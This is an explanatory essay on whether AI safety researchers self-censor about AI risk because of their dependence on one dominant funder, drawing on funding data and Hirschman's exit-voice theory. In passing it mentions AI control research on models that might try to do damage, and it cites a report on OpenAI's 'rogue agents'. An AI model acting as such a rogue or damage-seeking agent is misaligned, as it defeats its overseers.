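# Dependence on a dominant funder and public disagreement about AI risk

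## The funder, the field and the disagreements in question

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of it happens in nonprofits, and most of their philanthropic money has come from a married couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. People in the field disagree, often by a factor of ten or more, about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some of them also suspect that colleagues whose salaries depend on this money keep quiet when their own estimate differs from the usual one.

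### Who does the research and who pays for it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their safety teams out of company funds. Academics have university salaries and need outside grants mostly for students and computing. Independent researchers rely on a series of personal grants. Dozens of nonprofits also work in the field, including Redwood Research, which works on "AI control" (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to); METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can carry out on their own; and Epoch AI, which publishes data on the pace of AI progress.

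About 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations and teams devoted to AI safety in 2025, a little over half of them on technical questions and the rest on policy, forecasting and advocacy. That count misses many academics who do safety work without using the label, and who are probably the least dependent on the funder. Only about one in six of the safety papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, had a visible tie to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Worries about silence concern a fairly small, grant-funded community, but "the field" can also mean a much larger body of researchers, most of whom have never applied to Open Philanthropy.

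Nonprofits in that group depend on grants because they have few customers, and the obvious customers are the companies whose models they test. Coefficient Giving (2025) made a version of this argument when it announced its new name, saying that frontier firms benefit immediately from faster progress while other people bear most of the risk. Government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, according to Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive. When Smith (2026) asked him in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* whether something like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger said it clearly would not.

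Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) ranks Coefficient Giving as the biggest funder by far. That makes it a dominant funder, one that supplies so much of a field's money that most grantees could not soon replace its funding.

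Its reach also goes beyond the organisations it pays directly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers that began with five fellows. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the programme now takes around 100 people per cohort, and that its alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government bodies. So a researcher at an AI company may well owe their career to the funder's grants, even if they receive none today.

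### Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

The money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists the couple and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, as the foundation's three board members. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Tuna. The couple instead worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a separate research and grantmaking project, which they intended other donors to use too. That project became Open Philanthropy, and GiveWell (2017) dates its independence to June 2017.

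Coefficient Giving is legally separate from its main funders but not at arm's length from them. The staff who investigate and recommend grants work for Coefficient Giving LLC, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four people on its board: Tuna as chair, Moskovitz, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell. Tuna and Moskovitz, the couple who supply most of the money, therefore hold half the board seats at the organisation that advises them on spending it.

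Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a typical grant is made. An investigator finds a possible grantee and consults senior colleagues. An investigation follows, which usually lasts one to three months and takes around 20 hours of the applicant's time. Senior staff then approve the grant conditionally or turn it down. If they approve it, the recommendation goes to the body that will pay, which may be a public charity that Coefficient Giving runs, an outside institution that manages donors' funds, or Good Ventures. That body does its own legal checks and has the formal right to refuse.

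More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and most of the rest were cancelled or postponed at the grantee's request. This figure covers only proposals that reached conditional approval, so it doesn't prove that the staff decide and the donors merely sign. A donor known to dislike a kind of work can stop it much earlier, since staff have little reason to spend three months on a proposal they expect the donor to decline.

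This has happened with whole topics. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and to stop entering new ones by default. Staff at Open Philanthropy had wanted to explore research on whether AI systems could have moral standing, but Good Ventures was not willing to fund it, though it reopened that area in October 2025. The 99.5% figure does not count refusals of this sort. Staff could still recommend such work to other donors, but those donors had their own preferences and turned down most of what they saw.

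So an application can fail because an investigator or senior staff reject it or, in practice, because it conflicts with a donor's preferences, which staff have already taken into account. The applicant usually cannot tell which. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that it had reduced the approvals required, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides its main investigator. For a researcher wondering whether a public remark could hurt an application, this reduces the number of people whose opinion matters to about two.

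Good Ventures remained Coefficient Giving's largest partner after the renaming on 18 November 2025, and planned to give more. The organisation turned its programme areas into funds that any large donor can join, and began to present itself as an adviser to many philanthropists. Contributions from other donors were already growing, from more than $100 million in 2024 to, by its own count, more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025. But those totals cover every cause, not only AI, and two of the best-known shared funds deal with lead poisoning and economic growth.

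### Risk estimates and timelines

A risk estimate is a stated probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, such as doing nearly all valuable work. People often discuss the two together, but neither implies the other. For example, someone can expect human-level AI in three years and think it will probably turn out fine.

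Published estimates of AI risk range from well under 1% to near certainty. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median "superforecaster" (a person with a strong record of accurate prediction) put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The Center for AI Safety reported in its September 2026 newsletter that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. At the same time, Hubinger judged current models low-risk. At the high end, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a book in 2025 titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

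These estimates differ in the outcome they cover, which may be extinction or any loss of control, and in the period, which may end in 2100 or last ten years. The claim in the book title is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, published several of his own estimates together, including 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. A journalist could quote either as Christiano's estimate. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of a takeover within three years was high, but gave no percentage.

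Timelines vary almost as widely. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress than many colleagues, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Many people at the frontier companies would call that conservative.

The prevailing estimate that a researcher might be afraid to dispute depends on whose estimates one counts. Putting the risk from AI at 5% by the end of the century would be dissent among superforecasters like those of 2022, where it would be alarmingly high, at more than ten times the median. It would also be dissent at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where it would sound complacent.

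The views of the funder's own staff are not a fixed reference point either. In 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised it above 10%. Carlsmith left in 2025, as did Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who had also worked on the big questions of AI strategy, so outsiders have fewer staff reports from which to guess the funder's view. In the interview with Smith, Berger said the original case for funding AI safety was that the outcome had a low probability but enormous stakes, though he gave no number.

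Berger was at first something of a sceptic. In the March 2026 letter he admitted that colleagues with short timelines had predicted the past few years better than he had, and that for several years he had half expected a slowdown that never came. He conceded in a footnote that extrapolating in this way is also how bubbles form. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she had not fully felt the urgency of AI safety at first, and that the accumulating evidence of progress and her trust in colleagues changed her mind. By September 2026 the person leading the AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking had shorter timelines too, but was still uncertain and thought most of the work would be worth funding even if AI arrived late.

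All of these shifts were in the same direction, and most were about timelines. A good record of predicting the speed of AI progress is some reason to listen to a person on risk, but it is weak evidence about whether fast AI progress ends in catastrophe. Sceptics of high risk estimates can fairly say so, but they may not feel free to. A view that was ordinary inside the funder in 2016 could be awkward to hold there now, even if nobody had forbidden it.

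### Four kinds of dissent

A researcher who departs from the common view in public might be saying any of several quite different things.

Downward dissent is the view that the risk is lower than the prevailing estimate. In its strong form, it is the view that AI poses no catastrophic risk worth planning for, which, if true, would remove the reason for most of the funder's AI safety grants. Upward dissent is the view that the risk is higher. People who hold it often demand that companies stop building frontier systems, and argue that research grants to make those systems safer are a distraction.

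Methodological critics question how people estimate the risk, without taking a position on how large it is. A common method is to split the path to catastrophe into steps, guess the probability of each given the ones before, and multiply. Six steps at 80% each give about 26%, and six at 90% give about 53%, so a modest change in each guess doubles the answer. A critic can point out that nobody has a track record of predicting such events, or that a different choice of steps would have given a different answer. The same critic may privately think the danger is very great.

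A person can criticise the funder without having any view about AI risk. They might, for example, object to how quickly Good Ventures left certain causes, or to conflicts of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally from it, according to the *New York Times* article that Jacobine (2026) reproduced in part in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. A grantee who says this arrangement is inadequate is criticising their funders by name, which is different from posting an unusual estimate of AI risk.

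People on both sides often cite evidence about one kind of disagreement as if it applied to another. Open Philanthropy funded people who doubted that AI posed any catastrophic risk. That is good evidence that researchers can rate the risk lower than the funder does and still get grants, but it doesn't show that a grantee can safely criticise Moskovitz. Similarly, when Good Ventures leaves a topic, it shows that the donors prefer some topics to others. Critics who cite the exit as punishment for a risk estimate need further evidence that the estimate was the reason.

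Grantees' attacks on the leading AI companies, which defenders of the funder also cite, are rather weak evidence of independence. In the statement that Jacobine quoted, Moskovitz himself said that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down and stop racing, so a grantee who says the same is agreeing with the donor.

Does dependence on one dominant funder keep researchers from saying publicly what they believe about AI risk? Unvoiced views leave no record, so how could anyone tell whether researchers are withholding disagreement or simply agree?

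## How much of the money comes from one source

A researcher risks less by annoying Coefficient Giving if someone else would pay for the work. The fullest public list of other possible funders is a bulletin kept by Manifund, a platform where projects raise money publicly. The 1 November 2026 edition lists what each of thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($M) | Share | 2026, expected ($M) | Share |
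|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
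| Five smaller funders | 17.2 | 3.0% | 53 | 2.9% |
| Total | 566.2 | | 1,852 | |

The largest share doesn't measure how the rest is divided, so economists also use the Herfindahl index, the sum of every supplier's squared share. It ranges from close to 0 with many tiny suppliers to 1 with a single supplier. For 2025 the index is 0.54, of which Coefficient Giving contributes 0.522 (0.722²) and the seven others with recorded giving contribute 0.019 in total. For 2026 it is 0.33, with 0.292 from Coefficient Giving, 0.018 from the OpenAI Foundation, 0.012 from Longview and 0.008 from the other ten combined.

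Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. That number is a little under two for 2025 and three for 2026. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18.

### How far to trust these figures

The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is the total of two public grant lists, so it leaves out unpublished grants. One of the lists also covers catastrophic risks in general. By its own count, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). Using that number instead gives a share of 69%, so the share is about 70% with either figure.

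The 2026 column is much less reliable because it mixes grants already made with plans. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by November the foundation still hadn't published a list of the AI grants it had described as nearly final in June. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share is 62% and the index is 0.42, so nearly half of the apparent fall since 2025 depends on grants that outsiders can't check. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that has since disappeared, and an earlier edition of the bulletin gave the figure as $350 million. An informal 2026 estimate that used a narrower definition of AI safety put Coefficient Giving at about $1.2 billion out of $1.6 billion, or 75%, which would mean no fall since 2025.

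Some money also appears twice. Dustin Moskovitz personally supplied $29 million of the $63 million in this year's main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had previously distributed only money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz also promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together. Moving those sums to the Coefficient Giving row raises its share to 56%. This slightly overstates the couple's share, since other donors also give through Coefficient Giving.

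The table leaves out spending by companies, governments and universities. For example, a US government programme called AI Forge offers awards of about $1.5 million for a year of university-led research. Nonprofits like Redwood Research can't apply for these awards.

Even perfectly accurate figures for the whole field would not show how much any one organisation depends on Coefficient Giving. A share of 54% could mean that every organisation gets about half its budget from Coefficient Giving, or that about half of them get their whole budget from it and the rest get nothing. People at an organisation that gets its whole budget from one funder would have far more reason to be careful about what they say than people at one that gets half.

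### Fewer alternatives than funders

Only six of the other twelve funders take general applications. Together, those six expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Moskovitz provides $34 million of that $142 million, which leaves $108 million from other sources.

Redwood's latest grant from Coefficient Giving is worth $35 million a year, so replacing it would take about a third of everything those six offer. In practice it would be even harder, because BlueDot Impact's grants only go up to $200,000 and Manifund's to $500,000, and the Transformative AI Fund's rarely exceed $300,000. An independent researcher who needs $100,000 for the year is in a much better position than a large nonprofit, because they can apply to several funders.

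The richer funders mostly look for grantees themselves. Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. They also specialise. Macroscopic focuses on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, while Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe. A group doing technical work in California may not interest either, whatever the group has said in public.

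The same few people also advise several donors. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says most of the capital is waiting for a tiny number of advisers to find and vet projects. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Schmidt Sciences, which funds academic research, has an advisory board that includes the head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy. A researcher who has made a bad impression on three or four people may therefore have hurt their chances with more funders than it seems, though none of this is evidence that anyone passes on grudges.

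Funders may also follow one another. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). FAR.AI could presumably survive losing any one of them, unless the others took the loss as a bad sign. The announcement doesn't show whether they would. But the donors who turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations were not simply copying it.

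How much the alternatives help also depends on which way someone disagrees. Someone who thinks the risk is higher than Coefficient Giving's staff do has real options, though small ones. Tallinn wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, and the evaluators at Lightcone Commons include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Someone who thinks the risk is low has fewer options, because nearly every funder in the table gives out of worry about AI. Manifund observed in the summer that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

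Smaller funders also impose restrictions. In a 2026 conversation published by Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, Oliver Habryka complained that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked its fast grants to all advocacy organisations. About 25 groups had been expecting the money, and Habryka guessed that the delay affected between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, and said this episode pushed him to build Lightcone Commons, which competes with the fund. However, the chief executive of the company that runs the fund's rounds also admitted to confusion and delayed decisions.

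### The dispute over 95%

Habryka had already argued publicly in late 2024 about how concentrated the funding was with Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than twenty donors besides Good Ventures. Habryka answered that Good Ventures still made up at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, specifically for his own team.

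They disagreed partly about what to count. Habryka wanted to leave out any grant that a donor would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice. He also gave Open Philanthropy only about half the credit for one large pooled fund they discussed, the equivalent of $10 million a year. He estimated that Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year, so it would take three such funds to reach even 5% of that.

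Muehlhauser was right if all the outside money counts. Habryka put Good Ventures' giving at $600 million, and Coefficient Giving counted about $100 million from other donors in 2024, which makes Good Ventures' share about 86%. If only half of the outside money counts, the share rises to 92%. Habryka had offered to bet that the share was above 90%, so he might have won the bet even though his 95% figure was wrong. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the outside money would have been given anyway.

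Good Ventures' share could be different again for AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly for global health, which should make Good Ventures' share of the AI grants higher than its share overall. On the other hand, Muehlhauser mentioned tens of millions of dollars a year from other donors for work on global catastrophic risks, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had dropped. Open Philanthropy committed only $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, so even $20 million from other donors would noticeably lower Good Ventures' share. Habryka also conceded that he knew little about AI policy funding, and that the share there might be well below 95%. About 90% seems a fair guess for AI work as a whole, with a higher share for technical research and a lower one for policy.

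### How the field came to rely on one donor

Much of the concentration exists because Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, when few other donors took the subject seriously. For most of 2022 the concentration looked temporary, because Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had opened a grantmaking arm that February. The new arm, called the Future Fund, planned to give at least $100 million in its first year.

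FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Nonprofits that had counted on promised grants never got them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that some nonprofits that had been paid faced demands to return the money. The first serious attempt to add a second big funder therefore left the field more dependent on its existing one. It also taught grantees that a new donor can be riskier than an old one. Moskovitz later wrote that with FTX "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the problem again after FTX collapsed.

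When Good Ventures withdrew from several areas of work in 2024, Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophic risks. He argued that more donors would make grantees' income steadier and reduce the time and energy that Good Ventures' outsized role required of it.

Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy was itself to blame. He had worked for years on the system behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and then on Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to let donors other than Tallinn give through a similar process. Open Philanthropy had declined to support either and, he said, had repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. When he last asked, staff took six months and then turned down everything except LessWrong before he had told them what the rest would cost.

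Another participant objected that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for such projects, since a scheme financed by Open Philanthropy would hardly be independent of it. Habryka answered that he had wanted money for software and running costs, not for the grants themselves, and conceded that leaving this to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision". He thought the discouragement had done more damage, though most of it had come through casual conversations with Open Philanthropy staff and people close to them. This account comes from a single applicant whose proposals had failed, but Moskovitz didn't dispute it. He wrote that he was sorry if staff had dissuaded Habryka, that he too wanted more funders, and that he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

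Since then both the donor and the organisation have acted in line with what they said. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy publicly conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and asked others to correct its blind spots. Moskovitz's $5 million for Lightcone Commons went to a platform that Habryka himself had designed. But Coefficient Giving has also grown very fast. It committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, more than any other funder in Manifund's table expects to give all year.

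### Money from the AI companies

Money from Anthropic and OpenAI could change this. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the two companies' stock market listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, or roughly $37 billion a year if the owners spent a tenth of it each year. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would match the total in Manifund's table for 2026.

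Very little of it has arrived. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, went through the small print after Anthropic's listing in November and found three separate pools:

- Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. It has announced no timetable for distributing them.
- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company's match would add about $53 billion at $95 a share. Most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.
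- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell.

The match is firmer than the founders' pledges. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had already recorded a large expense in the accounts it showed investors. Some employees may also have given already, since Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February. But the payments Canelakes could identify were small or for other purposes. Anthropic promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and similar causes. Larger commitments cover a fellowship scheme and research on AI and jobs. Another $40 million went to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

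By late September, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments and paid out nearly $200 million. Those totals cover all its programmes, including medical research, and the amount paid out for AI safety is unknown.

This money might free researchers from depending on Coefficient Giving. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and if they disagree about what to fund, a researcher turned down by one could ask another. Berger described them to Smith as just a bunch of individuals. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Berger also doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

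Sceptics reply that these people share an employer and a financial interest in its success. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects more of the money to go to work that makes Anthropic look responsible than to groups that want development to stop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, has written that the company's staff could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky.

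TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that budgets for scrutinising the AI companies will now rise and fall with the companies' share prices. A researcher who persuaded the public that these companies were dangerous, or that their prospects were exaggerated, could then reduce the funding for this research. But one critical report is unlikely to move a trillion-dollar company's share price, so this is more a danger to the field's stability than a reason for any one person to keep quiet.

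If the new donors let Coefficient Giving or Longview choose grantees, as busy people often would, the same organisations will still decide who gets funded. Smith called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives, although Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

The organisations that assess AI models have the hardest choice about whose money to accept. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI does accept money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees when Transformer looked in March 2026. METR's rule protects its independence from the companies it evaluates, but it also rules out much of the new money and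 leaves METR more reliant on the older donors. If Anthropic's staff start giving through Coefficient Giving's shared funds, METR would have to decide whether a grant from those funds still counts as independent.

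## Hirschman's theory of exit and voice under monopoly

New donors would give researchers another source of funding, but people who can leave sometimes do that instead of speaking more freely. The standard work on this is the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, about how firms, schools, political parties and states find out that they are getting worse. Hirschman argued that a monopoly can make people complain either more or less, depending on conditions that he only partly spelled out. Later scholars who specified the rest came to opposite conclusions.

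### Two ways to notice a decline

Hirschman imagines an organisation whose quality has slipped but which could still recover if its managers knew something was wrong. They can find out in two ways, which he calls exit and voice. Exit means that customers stop buying or members resign, and the managers see the numbers fall. Voice is any attempt to change an unsatisfactory situation from within, by private complaint or public protest. Exit is quick and requires no explanation. Voice takes more effort and may achieve nothing, but managers can learn from a complaint what went wrong.

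Economists of the time mostly ignored voice. Hirschman quoted Milton Friedman, who favoured school vouchers because parents could then express their views of a school directly, by taking their children out of it. Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might think the direct way for parents to express their views is to tell the school.

Hirschman first treats voice as a residual, the dissatisfaction that remains once some people have left. If 30 of a firm's 100 unhappy customers switch to a competitor, the other 70 might protest. If nobody can switch, all 100 might protest, and managers can learn of the problem only through voice. On this view, people should use voice more when exit is harder, so a field with one dominant funder should have many complaining grantees.

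Some evidence supports the idea that people use voice more when exit is harder. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections and a Survey of Recent Contributions* (Hirschman, 1980; first published 1974) describes a 1966 survey of residents of Columbus, Ohio. Black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status in similar areas to respond to neighbourhood problems with political action. Housing segregation gave them fewer places to move to. Another study found that Italian provinces with little emigration before the First World War had more socialist voters and more militant workers than provinces that many people left.

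These are only correlations, and the Italian study attributed much of the difference to how people owned and farmed land. The people who stayed also had many neighbours with the same complaint and politicians who wanted their votes, whereas grantees can't vote out members of Coefficient Giving's board.

### Locked-in customers and lazy monopolies

Hirschman got the idea for the book in Nigeria. The state railway there was losing freight to lorries, even on routes that should have suited trains, such as carrying peanuts about 800 miles to the ports. Competition did not make the railway improve, because its managers expected the national treasury to cover its losses. Public anger would have been harder to ignore than lost revenue, but the customers who cared most about reliable transport were the first to switch to lorries, and once they left they stopped complaining.

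From cases like this, Hirschman concluded that having no exit at all is better than having a little, provided that two conditions hold:

- Exit doesn't make the organisation improve, but it does draw away the customers or members who are most alert to quality and most likely to act.
- Voice would become effective if those people had to stay.

The railway met the first condition. Chapter 5, "How Monopoly Can Be Comforted by Competition", casts doubt on the second. Being locked in doesn't ensure that people will speak, or that anyone will listen. Threatening to join a rival is one of the best ways to influence an organisation, and nobody can make that threat if there is no rival. Hirschman later observed that the possibility of exit makes people less willing to develop voice but better able to use it effectively. Whether a second large funder would encourage open disagreement about AI risk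 depends on which effect is bigger.

The same chapter describes what Hirschman called a lazy monopoly, which lets quality slip and whose managers are relieved when its most demanding critics leave. Economists usually worry about monopolists who squeeze as much profit as they can out of their customers. Hirschman called the result of lazy monopoly "an oppression of the weak by the incompetent". His examples included the US Post Office, whose richer customers could telephone or send a telegram if the mail was slow, and an electricity company in a poor country whose most demanding customers buy their own generators. Bad service can last for decades because the customers best able to press for improvement have found alternatives.

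A lazy monopolist may even encourage its critics to leave. A profit-seeking monopolist would charge its keenest customers more, but a lazy one would rather price them out of the market because they also complain the most. It can also keep them quiet by giving them "gold-plated" service while quality falls for everyone else. Hirschman's political example is a Colombian law that paid former presidents as many US dollars if they lived abroad as they would have received in pesos at home. A dollar was worth between five and ten pesos at the time, so a former president had a strong reason not to stay in Bogotá and criticise the new one.

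A funder could have the same effect without meaning to. A large multiyear grant would make an outspoken critic more secure but also remove their own reason to complain about how the funder treats smaller grantees. Outsiders couldn't tell from the grant alone which effect was stronger.

Critics can also stay but lose their influence. Hirschman drew on accounts of Lyndon Johnson's administration, in which officials who doubted the Vietnam War became known to their colleagues as the doubters. The colleagues listened politely but discounted the advice because they knew in advance what it would be. Hirschman thought US officials resigned in protest far too rarely.

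### A game between a grantee and a funder

Hirschman never wrote a formal model. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned his ideas into a game between a citizen and a government that has taken something from her. The citizen can leave, protest or put up with it. If she protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her she decides whether to leave or stay. They call putting up with it "loyalty", but it involves no affection, so "silence" is a better word when applying the model to a grantee.

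Suppose a funder stops paying for one line of a grantee's research because its staff expect powerful AI to arrive too soon for the work to matter. The grantee thinks this timeline is wrong. Getting the money back would be worth 1 to the grantee, and spending it elsewhere is worth 1 to the funder. The game has three other values. *E* is what the grantee gets by leaving, compared with 0 for staying on the new terms. *L* is the value to the funder of keeping the grantee. *c* is what the grantee loses by speaking, including time, awkwardness and any penalty. Clark and colleagues assume *L* and *c* are both positive.

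| What happens | Grantee gets | Funder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Grantee stays silent | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| Grantee leaves without speaking | *E* | 1 |
| Grantee speaks, funder gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| Grantee speaks, funder ignores it, grantee leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| Grantee speaks, funder ignores it, grantee stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Solving a game like this starts with the last move. By then, a grantee whose complaint has failed has already incurred *c*, so it leaves only if *E* is above 0. In that case, its threat to exit is credible.

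The funder can work out before it replies whether the grantee would leave if ignored. If the grantee would stay, ignoring the complaint is worth 1 + *L* to the funder and giving way is worth only *L*, so the funder ignores it. If the grantee would leave, ignoring the complaint is worth 1, so the funder gives way only if *L* is above 1, meaning that it values keeping the grantee more than the money.

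The grantee can work out how the funder would respond before it says anything. If the funder would give way, speaking is worth 1 − *c*, and the grantee speaks unless leaving is worth more. If the funder would ignore it, speaking only wastes *c*, so the grantee leaves if it has somewhere better to go and otherwise stays silent. Voice therefore works only if *L* > 1 and 0 < *E* ≤ 1 − *c*.

Suppose a second funder would support a grantee on slightly worse terms, so that *E* is 0.5, and let *c* be 0.2 and *L* be 1.5. If the first funder ignored the grantee's complaint, the grantee would leave, because leaving would give it 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and staying would give it −0.2. The first funder would then have 1 instead of the 1.5 it gets by responding, so it gives way. Speaking is therefore worth 0.8 to the grantee, compared with 0.5 for leaving without complaining and 0 for staying silent, so the grantee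 speaks and gets its money back.

Without the second funder, leaving means closing down, so *E* is −0.5. Everything else is the same. If the funder ignored this grantee's complaint, the grantee would stay, because staying would be worth −0.2 and leaving −0.7. The funder would get 2.5 by ignoring the complaint and 1.5 by giving way, so it would ignore the complaint. Speaking is therefore worth −0.2 to the grantee and silence is worth 0, so the grantee says nothing.

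Both grantees disagree with the funder, have lost the same amount of money and are equally useful to it. Nobody has threatened the silent grantee, and it would stay silent even if *c* were 0.01, because speaking would achieve nothing. Self-censorship means withholding a view for fear of a penalty, so staying silent only to avoid wasting an afternoon isn't self-censorship. A funder that had never punished anyone could therefore still have grantees who silently disagreed with it.

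Penalties matter more for the grantee that has an alternative. If *c* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, speaking is worth 0.4, and the grantee moves to the second funder without complaining. It would also leave silently if the second funder's terms were good enough to make *E* 0.9, even though the first funder would have given way. The railway customers similarly switched to lorries instead of complaining. If *L* were only 0.6, the first funder would let the grantee go, so complaining first would again be pointless.

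Gehlbach's earlier *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) links voice to exit differently. Members give something up to take part in setting policy, and in return they get a share of what everyone gains by avoiding departures. If nobody can credibly threaten to leave, there is no such gain to share.

### What silence can mean

A grantee with no other funder keeps its remaining grant, carries on working and doesn't complain. A grantee that agreed with the funder's timeline and thought it was right to cut the research would do the same, so Clark and colleagues warn against inferring people's preferences from whether they protest.

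Most observers in the 1980s considered East Germany's government stable and largely independent of its citizens' opinions, partly because so few of them protested. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out for the first time since 1961. Protesters soon filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin. It's unlikely that so many people had suddenly come to dislike the government that spring.

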